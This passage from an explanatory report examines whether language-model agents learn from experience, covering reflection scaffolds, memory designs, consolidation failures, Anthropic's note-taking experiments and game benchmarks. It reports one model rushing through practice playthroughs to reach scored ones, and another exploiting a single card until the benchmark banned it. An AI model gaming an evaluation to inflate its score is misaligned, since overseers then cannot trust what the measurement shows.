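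The prompts show what the system learned. For Library, the first prompt was a one-line instruction for the actor to explore systematically and examine objects. By episode 49, it had become a numbered list of commands worth 24 of the 30 available points, with a list of actions to avoid. The Detective prompt gave the exact turns through a hotel's corridors to the killer's room. The system did learn from experience, but each of these detailed prompts is a walkthrough of one fixed puzzle and would be useless in another game. J-TTL doesn't test whether learning transfers between games.

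He and colleagues give one example that would count as planning. In Library, the evolver added the command to ask a technician about some gates, which makes the technician leave and makes a later find possible. They describe this as finding an action that brings no immediate reward but helps later. However, the evolved prompt lists two points for that command, so the evolver could have identified it from the score alone.

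Removing prompt rewriting lowered the Detective score most, from 94% to 52%. Removing the selection rule lowered it to 68%, because the system would settle on a configuration that had scored well once by luck and could not recover when that configuration later failed.

### Training the reflector

Reflexion and EvoTest use a model with no special training to write the reflections. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model for this role, called the reflector. Its problem is harder than retrying because the actor gets new tasks each time and only one attempt at each. A walkthrough of an earlier task is no use, so the reflector has to write a prompt that helps with tasks of the same type that it hasn't seen.

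The reflector and the actor both start as Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, but only the reflector's weights are trained. In each training step, the reflector reads the actor's current prompt and its trajectories on three or five tasks, then writes eight candidate prompts. The actor retries the same tasks with each candidate, and GRPO adjusts the reflector's weights toward the prompts that helped the actor score best.

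They trained separate reflectors on ALFWorld and on MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds, and tested each on types of task that it had not met in training. These are the success rates when the reflector saw five trajectories at a time:

| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object and place it | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 28% | 28% | 41% |
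| MiniHack: cross a dark room | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| MiniHack: read an item | 29% | 32% | 40% |
| MiniHack: put on an item | 25% | 23% | 34% |
| MiniHack: zap a wand | 10% | 23% | 28% |

The trained reflector did better on all six tasks, by about nine points on average. With three trajectories at a time, its average advantage was about three points, and it did worse on the wand task. Its lessons were often simple facts about the environment. For example, after the actor failed to cool things, the reflector wrote a prompt directing it to the fridge.

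The gains over the initial prompt are probably inflated, because each run produced ten prompts and the published score is the highest that any of them achieved on the test tasks. This selection affects the trained and untrained reflectors alike, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the initial prompt.

The same problem weakens a second claim, that the reflector kept improving its prompts beyond the four rounds it had practised in training. Depending on the setting, between 32.5% and 55% of the best prompts came from rounds five to ten. If all ten prompts were equally good, about 60% of the best prompts would come from those rounds by chance, or somewhat fewer because ties went to the earlier prompt.

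Results were mixed when reflectors were transferred to a different environment. A reflector trained on MiniHack with five trajectories at a time beat the untrained one on four of the six ALFWorld task types, but one trained with three at a time did worse than the untrained one on all six. Shalev and colleagues suggest that small batches often contained no successes, so there was little to reward during training.

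### What reflection needs

Reflection works when the agent can reliably tell that it failed, correctly diagnoses why, and can test its new plan before relying on it. Text adventures and household chores make all three easier, because the score is exact, the relevant facts are visible in the transcript, and the agent can try the new plan under the same conditions in the next episode.

Poker is much less favourable to reflection. A good bet can lose to a lucky card, so one lost hand is weak evidence of a mistake. Nakayashiki's experiment showed that a lesson drawn from a chance failure can mislead a later session. To diagnose a loss, the agent also needs to know how the opponent plays, which it sees only in part. One more hand is a poor test of a new plan, and by the time the agent has played enough hands to judge it, the opponent may have changed.

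## What should an agent carry forward from past episodes?

Reflexion stores only its last one to three reflections, which is enough for a few retries of one task. Over hundreds of episodes, an agent produces far more material than its context can hold, so the designer of a memory scaffold has to choose what the agent keeps. The main options are full records of past episodes, short lessons drawn from them, and reusable code or step-by-step routines.

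### Records, lessons and code

The calling station in the poker test, an opponent that never folds, shows how full records and lessons differ. With full records, the harness copies the logs of earlier hands into the prompt, and the model has to work out again in every hand that this opponent never folds. A lesson stores only the conclusion, such as the earlier note to bet big with strong hands and not to bluff. The model can act on the lesson immediately, but it can't see how many hands support it.

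The agent might store code, such as a short program that takes the strength of its hand, the size of the pot and the opponent's folding rate, and returns a bet. In later hands, it runs the program instead of reasoning through each bet again. It can also test the program on old hands.

Researchers had built scaffolds of all these kinds by 2024. Voyager (2023) played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write programs. When a program completed a task, the harness stored it in a skill library with a short description. For a new task, the harness retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions, and the model could call them inside a new program. Voyager collected more kinds of items than earlier agents did, and when it ran without the library, its progress levelled off sooner.

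ExpeL compares successful and failed attempts and keeps a list of general insights, which it adds to the prompt for later tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model maintain a document of useful strategies while solving a series of problems, much like ACE's playbook. Agent Workflow Memory stores something between lessons and code. It extracts routines, such as the steps for finding a place on a map, from web-browsing trajectories and gives them to the model as text.

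### The same puzzles with different memories

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested several kinds of memory on the same tasks. The tasks were ARC puzzles, in which the solver uses examples to infer a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. Agents met each of 25 rules eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so they could reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

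On each puzzle, the agent could request up to eight demonstrations of the rule and submit up to eight answers. The penalty was one point for each demonstration or wrong answer and 16 points for failing the puzzle. The researchers measured how much memory reduced these penalties, as a percentage of the same agent's penalties when the harness wiped its memory before every puzzle. For example, an agent that receives four penalty points on a puzzle with its memory wiped and one point with its memory intact has a 75% reduction.

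After 200 puzzles, they froze each agent's memory. They then tested the agent on new grids for the 25 known rules and on 100 puzzles whose rules it had never met. These were some of the memories:

- The demonstration cache stores every demonstration that the agent has bought and replays it free when the puzzle returns. The model still has to infer the rule again.
- The program library asks the model for a Python program and stores it if it reproduces the demonstrations. When the puzzle returns, the harness runs the program first and asks the model to repair it if the answer is wrong.
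- With notes, a general-purpose harness called prime-agent lets the model save what it likes after each puzzle.
- With guided notes, the same harness also gives the model expert instructions to check, save and reuse one program per puzzle.

The table shows the savings for a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, and a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Memory | Known rules, Qwen3.5 9B | Known rules, GLM-5.3 Flash | New rules, GLM-5.3 Flash |
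|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | −1% | 12% | 0% |
| Demonstration cache | 37% | 44% | −2% |
| Guided notes | 3% | 74% | 7% |
| Program library | 65% | 81% | 5% |

Neither of the savings from unguided notes is distinguishable from zero. The cache did much better, although it involves no learning beyond reusing information the agent already had. Stored programs saved the most because the agent no longer had to infer the rule. But this design depends on an easy, reliable way to check whether a program reproduces the demonstrations, and there is no equivalent check for a poker strategy.

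None of the savings on new rules is distinguishable from zero either. The agents made savings only on problems they had already seen, and did not get better at solving problems in general.

Training the weights gave a different result. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B between puzzles to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, which saved 57% on known rules and 29% on new ones. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when two users with different puzzles shared one learner, its success rate on new rules rose from about 18% to 62%. Some of that gain came from learning to use the harness. The small model was also copying a stronger one, so this isn't evidence that an agent can improve as much from its own attempts.

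### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Lessons, unlike records, have to be updated as experience accumulates. In most lesson stores, the model does this by rewriting the existing lessons after each episode or batch of episodes, which researchers call consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that consolidation often helps at first but later does harm. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, an agent with Agent Workflow Memory succeeded on 64% of test tasks when its memory came from 8 examples, but on only 20% with 128 examples, the same as with no memory. Agents that had the raw trajectories in their context didn't show this decline.

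Bad episodes can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers took 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had the model write lessons from the correct solutions, one puzzle at a time. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles with those lessons in its prompt. When it instead processed all 19 solutions together, it still solved every puzzle.

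The starting figure of 100% is inflated because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. A larger version of the experiment avoids most of this problem. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% per attempt without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles affects the first and tenth rounds alike, so it can't explain the drop of about 17 points between them.

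Zhang and colleagues traced the damage to how the model generalises. It sometimes merged lessons from puzzles that had nothing important in common. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as an agent might shorten "do not bluff against players who never fold" to "do not bluff". When it saw many near-identical episodes, it wrote lessons that applied only to those episodes.

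They also compared lessons with plain trajectory logs on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Qwen3.5 27B completed 66% of the tasks without memory and 73% with the logs. It completed 68% with either Agent Workflow Memory or Dynamic Cheatsheet, and 65% with ACE. ACE beat the logs only in a version that used correct solutions, with which the model completed 76%. Full history also did better than ACE on Continual Learning Bench.

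Records eventually outgrow the context, though, and past transcripts barely helped in EvoTest's text adventures. A scaffold can avoid some of the damage from consolidation by keeping the records and consolidating less often. When the researchers let models choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate each episode, the models mostly kept the raw episodes and were about twice as accurate as when they had to consolidate every time.

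### Other ways that memory does harm

A wrong lesson can also keep an agent from discovering the mistake. Suppose one tool succeeds 85% of the time and another 60%. The better tool fails on its first use, and the agent writes a note to avoid it. If the agent follows the note, it never uses the better tool again, so it never gets evidence that the note is wrong. Over the next 100 jobs, it succeeds about 60 times instead of 85. Nakayashiki's experiment with two tools showed that models do sometimes write and follow lessons like this.

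The same thing could happen in poker, since an agent that never bluffs can't discover that a new opponent folds.

Full records carry a similar risk. Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a tendency they call experience-following: when a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. If the stored output was a mistake, the agent is likely to repeat it.

Code is easier to correct than prose because the agent can test it on old episodes without playing new ones. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two versions of an agent that plays unfamiliar video-game-like puzzles. An early version kept its memory as prose and over time compressed 2,416 entries into 106, but it could not run a prose rule against the recorded game. The later version writes its rules as scripts. If a script predicts something different from what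 happened, the mismatch shows that the agent's model of the game needs revision.

A correct note can become false when the world changes. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which the facts reversed partway through. After the reversal, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, and one that replaced old entries with the latest ones did no better. An agent with no memory scored 0.31.

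Finally, a good note can't help an agent that never sees it. One harness tested on the Continual-ARC puzzles stored a rule for every puzzle that came back, but it chose only six memory entries to show the model, before receiving the puzzle. Lorica reports that the right rule appeared on only 40 of 154 occasions, or 26%. Choosing six entries at random would have done almost as well, including the right rule 24% of the time if the store held one entry for each of the 25 rules. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that retrieval errors become a bigger problem as a store grows, unless someone prunes it.

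### Anthropic's experiments with notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how successive Claude models decide what to write down. The post treats a note as a prediction, because the agent has to judge what will be useful before it knows what comes next.

One experiment used the video game Pokémon Red, in which the player explores a large map, fights battles and earns badges that mark progress. Each model started with a folder that it could read and write. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, compares two of the models after about 10,000 steps:

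| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges earned | 1 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. The game kept changing, so these files went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time looking through them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

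Claude Fable 5 left out of its memory files anything the screen already showed, such as its money or its position on the map. One file held its current goal, plans for upcoming fights and rules for using the memory. The others held routes and lessons about how the game works. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, normally one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it wrote a note to change the timing of its button presses after three failures in a row. It added that the change had worked immediately, though one success after seven failures could also be luck.

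Claude Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

These notes contain more strategy than most of the memories in this section because they include plans as well as facts. But the comparison doesn't show how much the notes helped, since Claude Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have got further with any memory. Giving each model the other's notes would help separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the model.

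Lenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their puzzles, with GLM-5.3 Flash writing notes for the weaker Qwen3.5 9B. The notes saved Qwen 6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. When GLM had expert instructions for writing them, the saving was 1%. It reached 34% only when Qwen also had the expert instructions. So good notes were not enough unless the weaker model could also use them.

The other main experiment used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude answered each question in a new session, learned the correct answer, and could then write to a memory folder that later sessions could read. To learn from a mistake, it had to record the failure, form a hypothesis about the cause, test it, and store the result as a rule. The models differed in how much of this they did:

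- Claude Sonnet 4.6 formed hypotheses but left them untested in scattered files.
- Claude Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Claude Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed once the grader had accepted them, and wrote corrections for wrong ones.
- Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process. Most of its entries gave a rule along with how it knew that the rule was right.

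박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, reports that memory raised the average scores of the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, and Claude Opus 5 from 0.564 to about 0.82. If the maximum is 1, memory closed more than half of each model's gap to a perfect score. In earlier tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gained 25% on this task, but the harness was different, so the results are only loosely comparable.

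Checking hypotheses is an improvement in how these models learn, but in this task they mostly learned how to query one particular database.

### Dreaming

An agent that writes notes during an episode can't know which of them will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature has Claude reread its notes and the transcripts of past sessions between episodes, correct mistakes and reorganise what it has stored. Anthropic added the feature to its managed agents in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026).

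An error in the Pokémon experiment shows how dreaming can help. The player has to cross Mt. Moon from west to east. A building called a Pokémon Center is near the western entrance, and so is a one-way ledge that drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude wrongly noted that the Center was on the eastern side.

According to 机器之心, Claude then walked out of the Center, concluded that the mountain was behind it, and marked Mt. Moon as finished. It then fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it blamed the fall on walking too far west and kept its mistaken belief about which side it was on. The note influenced how Claude interpreted the fall, which should have corrected the mistake.

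The researchers then ran dreaming on the folder that contained this note. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the error and corrected the note. It then went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city when using the corrected notes. With the original notes, it fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to a previous town and had not reached that city when the run ended.

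This is a single case, but it fits what Zhang and colleagues found about consolidation. Dreaming worked here because Claude could still check the note against the transcripts. If Claude had kept only its notes, it could have tidied them without noticing the error.

Dreaming can also organise material that the agent has never acted on. In one test, Claude Opus 5 spent up to 128 sessions building a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 company documents. On 25 questions about the documents, answers that used only the wiki met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. Answers that used only search met 53%, and answers that used both met 61%. The wiki was therefore more useful as a guide to the documents than as a replacement for them.

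But a wiki can also fail to condense its sources. In another test, 115 kilobytes of source material became a 203-kilobyte wiki. When several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms, they overwrote each other's work, and a brief based on the resulting wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failure and rewrote the instructions so that each contract had its own page. A brief based on the new wiki covered all 57, according to Lorica.

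Dreaming should be better at correcting facts than strategies. Claude could find the Pokémon Center's location in the transcripts, but transcripts can't show what would have happened if an agent had bluffed in hands where it didn't. To correct a strategic lesson such as "don't bluff", the agent would have to try bluffing.

### Whether better models need less elaborate memory

Some of Anthropic's results suggest that designers can leave more to the model as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened its memory files less than half the time before answering. Telling it to read them first and test its hypotheses nearly doubled its score on the database task, and Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model. Claude Sonnet 5 read its files first nine times out of ten without being told to.

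Detailed rules could even hurt the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 did well when they knew only that a memory folder existed. When the researchers told them to record only failures, they lost most of the benefit of memory, probably because correct answers in this task are also worth recording. A correct answer confirms where some of the data is stored and how to query it. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only brief guidance about when to write a note and lets them decide the rest.

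The puzzle results in Continual-ARC suggest the opposite. GLM-5.3 Flash saved 12% when it chose its own notes and 74% with expert instructions to store programs, so it could use a good method but didn't adopt it unprompted. It is a smaller model than the ones Anthropic tested, and the puzzles were less familiar than a database.

Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct test with strong models. They gave each model full control of its memory in a coding harness and measured its accuracy on ARC puzzles as it worked through 400 steps:

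| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The researchers conclude that memory helps and then decays, even in strong models. The table exaggerates this pattern, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so we should expect some fall from it. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5 gained eight points, GLM 5.2 gained nothing, and the other two lost ten. Even the strongest model would have done better by the end without memory. However, if the test had 50 puzzles, as in the researchers' related experiments, ten points is only five puzzles.

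Anthropic's newest models may well do better, but its database task has only 40 questions, which may be too few for this kind of decay to appear. Better models seem to need fewer rules about what to write. They still need the original records and a way to check their notes against those records. Huang and Ma's more careful memory system succeeded, which suggests that such checks can help.

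## Do agents get better at a strategy game by playing it again?

In most of the experiments so far, agents improved by remembering facts, such as which column holds a price. Two benchmarks from 2026 use games in which early choices limit later ones, so a player also has to plan. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives agents the full rulebook of an obscure board game and has them play it repeatedly. Learn2Play Bench uses twenty invented games with hidden rules that the agent must work out first.

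### A board game with ten playthroughs

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, deals with creatures and obstacles, and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised it and because it uses cards, so weak vision shouldn't hold the models back. The player also has to plan both before the game, when building a 24-card deck, and during it, when deciding each turn how to use the cards. The benchmark covers only the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours.

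The deck is also the player's health and clock. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who rushes toward an objective without first dealing with a hostile creature loses cards and therefore later turns.

Each run consists of ten playthroughs. The agent knows from the start that only the last two count, so it can use the first eight for practice. It has the rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map and a folder for notes. The harness compacts the context when it reaches a limit, usually 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This happens several times per playthrough, so the agent needs its notes to carry specific information from one playthrough to the next.

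A playthrough earns one point for each of 21 objectives, which include completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events. The agent has to discover what the objectives are, so a rising score could mean that it plays better or only that it remembers where to find them.

### No improvement in July 2026

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 July 2026, it found little evidence of learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same throughout 30 playthroughs, and far below the 20 objectives one experienced player had reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but they did so from their first playthrough.

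Fatigue is a more direct measure of how well the agents played. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, so a day lasts about 15 rounds. A random player loses 3.5, so a day lasts about 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round, about halfway between the two, but their days lasted only 7.7 rounds, much closer to random play. Practice didn't help them avoid fatigue, so they weren't getting better at the game's basic tactics.

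The models also made poor use of their practice. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, so a player with many practice games should try several. But each model used the same type of deck in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and sometimes in all of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Claude Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

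Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. It raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the quality of the agents' own notes wasn't the only problem. A later guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, helped more. Following a finished plan may be easier for these models than building one from general advice.

These results may understate what the models could learn. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised it as a game but concluded that its setup held learning back. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it wants to measure how well models organise their notes and prepare for compaction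 themselves. In its own informal trials, Claude Code, Codex and code execution had not raised scores significantly. The July result therefore applies to models that get little help from their harness, and a better memory scaffold might have changed it.

### Improvement later in 2026

At the end of July, Epoch AI introduced a learning score:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two playthroughs with no practice

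In the run without practice, the agent knows it has to score as high as possible immediately. Both terms take the better of two playthroughs, so the practised agent doesn't benefit from extra chances at a high score. Focused training on the game would raise both terms, so it wouldn't necessarily raise the learning score. The measure is similar to gain, but the run without practice isn't stateless, since the agent can still take notes and the first playthrough can help with the second.

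Results improved over the following months:

| Date | Models | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | No improvement over 10 or 30 playthroughs |
| Late July 2026 | Models tested at the time of the audit | Learning scores negative or indistinguishable from zero |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 more objectives, in one experimental setting |
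| October 2026 | Other frontier models | 2 to 3 more objectives |
| After 9 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | Substantial improvement over 10 playthroughs |

The last row comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. The analysis must date from after 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Ou calls these three models the first to improve substantially, which seems to conflict with Claude Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives. One possible explanation is that the earlier gain came from only one of several settings, so it may have been partly luck.

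The smaller October gains are also hard to separate from noise. Epoch AI now samples each score five times. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of three objectives, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.9

A gain of two or three objectives would then be consistent with no learning, while a gain of five would be fairly clear evidence of it. Changing the compaction limit also moved some models' scores by one to three objectives. GPT-5.5 did better with the lower limit and Claude Fable 5 with the higher one. Epoch AI therefore runs Claude Fable models with a much larger context than other models, which may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.2 learned more.

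Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. This fits Anthropic's Pokémon experiment, but in both cases it is unclear how much the notes themselves helped.

### The card that Epoch AI banned

One jump in scores came from exploiting a single card. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra found a way to use the card to bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel planning. It achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Earlier models had played the card without using it to full effect, while the best human player had found the same trick.

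Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card. The ban makes sense for measuring learning, but it also excludes some impressive strategy, since the player has to see how one card changes the value of everything that follows. However, a perfect score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra learned to use the card this way by practising or worked it out from the card's text at the start.

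The same update added a harness in which a lead agent can assign up to four subagents to play games at the same time. Epoch AI had noticed that models kept trying the same strategies, and it wanted to see whether a team would explore more.

### How people compared

Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the creators' personal and professional networks between 15 July and 15 August 2026, and 13 of them completed the experiment. They had varying experience with the game and played through nearly the same text interface as the agents. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. They also had ten playthroughs, with the last two scored, though they could finish early. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best player.

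Comparing how much people and agents learned is harder. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI subtracts the best of a person's first two playthroughs from the best of the last two. This could exaggerate human learning, because people knew that the early playthroughs didn't count. But Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that people made a serious effort from the start.

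Measured learning also depends on a player's starting level. Before the human study, Epoch AI guessed that new players would complete between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt, mostly toward the lower end. If a person improves from 3 to 15 objectives and an agent from 8 to 15, the person has learned more by this measure, although both end up equally good. Ou's finding that agents learn almost as much as people therefore doesn't mean that agents play almost as well, or that they would catch up with more practice. Epoch AI stopped running 18-playthrough tests in September because the extra practice had consistently made little difference.

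### Twenty games with hidden rules

Li and colleagues published Learn2Play Bench in October 2026. Its games have rules that conflict with common sense or don't appear in existing games. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. The agent sees a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to infer the rules from the results. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so the agent doesn't have to separate a bad decision from bad luck, as it would in poker.

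Each agent plays fifteen easier games for five episodes each and five harder games for ten episodes each, in three independent trials. The easier and harder groups count equally toward the overall score. Ten of the twenty games are identical in every episode, while the other ten keep the same rules but change the characters, objects or layout.

Li and colleagues define learning gain as the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few. They average two episodes at each end of a five-episode game and three at each end of a ten-episode game. Unlike gain, learning gain doesn't involve a stateless run.

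They tested eleven models in OpenCode, a coding harness that lets a model use files and run programs while it plays. These are the results for seven of them and for the best human players. Scores are normalised, and the peak is the highest score in each trial, averaged over trials and games.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
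| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

All eleven models improved with repeated play. But in a simpler harness that discarded the history after every episode, Kimi K3 barely improved and Claude Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1, so the improvement depended on what the agents carried forward. An agent without memory can't get worse through practice, so the −5.1 also roughly indicates how much chance can affect learning gain. The top four models' gains differ by less than that, so their ranking could be due to chance.

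Agents clearly learned more here than in the early tests on Earthborne Rangers, probably because hidden rules give them a lot to learn that they can write down in a sentence. Once an agent knows that stealing lunches leads to promotion, its score can rise immediately. In Earthborne Rangers, the agent already has the rules and has to use them better. Its episodes are also much longer, and compaction keeps removing details, so the benchmarks differ in more than whether agents have to learn rules or strategy.

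The "best person" in each game is whichever of the 21 to 30 college students who played it had the highest peak, so that result reflects luck as well as skill, while a model's score is an average over three trials. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher mean than the best people and a higher peak than the top five. The results show that some people found better strategies than any agent did, but not that people generally learn better.

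The three best people did play differently from the agents. In the unchanging games, Li and colleagues found that the action sequences in consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for those people and 0.66 for the agents. After a worse episode, those people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Some of that difference comes from choosing people by their peak scores, which makes new personal bests more likely.

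The best people did better than Claude Opus 5.5 at GemForge and Grapevine, which require players to look for new strategies. The model did better at RedEye, which requires a long sequence of steps to rescue passengers, and at Model Auditor, where agents wrote programs to infer hidden rules and check their predictions. Some people tested less or stopped testing in later episodes of Model Auditor, perhaps because testing took too much effort.

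### What the agents carried forward

Li and colleagues also compared several kinds of memory in a common setup. One put the complete records of earlier episodes in the prompt and dropped the oldest if they no longer fitted. The others (Reflexion, EvoTest, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory) processed the records first, and Agent Workflow Memory used only the successful episodes.

| Memory | Kimi K3: mean | Kimi K3: learning gain | Claude Opus 5: mean | Claude Opus 5: learning gain |
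|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full records | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

With Kimi K3, full records did at least as well as every other method. Li and colleagues suggest that raw records let an agent recheck the evidence and revise a wrong conclusion, whereas a wrong rule, once written down, keeps influencing play. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeatedly rewriting lessons does damage. With Claude Opus 5, however, EvoTest had a higher mean than full records and Reflexion was about equal, so processed lessons can work well with some models. Agent Workflow Memory did worst of the memory methods with both models, probably because failures are a large part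 of the evidence when an agent is trying to discover hidden rules.

With EvoTest, Kimi K3's mean score was 16 points higher than with no history, but its learning gain was only 1.8. Learning gain is the average of the last two episodes minus the average of the first two, so it can understate fast improvement. If an agent scores 20 in the first of five episodes and 50 in the other four, it has improved by 30 points, but its learning gain is only 15. EvoTest also changes how the agent tracks the game, so memory may not account for all 16 points.

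The harness made a larger difference than the choice among the better memory methods. Claude Opus 5 had a peak of 66.1 with EvoTest, 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, where its learning gain was 27.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, and its learning gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. It did about as well in Codex as Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode, so changing the harness made up for the gap between the two models.

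Li and colleagues argue that Claude Code and Codex help because developers train their models in these harnesses and design the harnesses around those models. OpenCode seems to do better than the fixed memory methods because it is more flexible. When something unexpected happens, the model can review earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan before its next move, instead of waiting until the episode ends to update its memory. With Kimi K3, OpenCode also used 56% fewer input tokens than the full-records method, partly because it carried out several actions from one model response.

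### GemForge: one failure becomes a ban

In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. In one run of Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a combination failed. The system then added a rule to the agent's prompt against trying many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

The rule went far beyond the evidence. Suppose a game has eight ingredients that combine in pairs, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible combinations. A failed pair rules out one of them. If the agent concludes that one of the two ingredients is useless, it avoids all seven pairs that contain it, six of which it hasn't tested. If the best recipe is among those six, the agent won't find it while it follows the rule.

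More practice can't correct this rule, just as it couldn't correct the note against using the better tool. An agent with full records could still notice that it had tested only one of the banned combinations. Li and colleagues suggest linking every stored rule to the episodes behind it, so that an agent can recheck the evidence. Storing the result more narrowly would also help, for example as "this pair failed once" instead of "avoid this ingredient".

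A different run of Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake. After several failed attempts, it concluded that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept repeating the recipes it knew. Those recipes reliably earned points, and each new experiment risked a lower score in that episode. Repeating them can be sensible for a player who considers only the next episode, but over ten episodes, one early experiment could gain many times the points it lost. The agents in Earthborne Rangers that kept choosing the same deck had the same problem.

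### When the game changes between episodes

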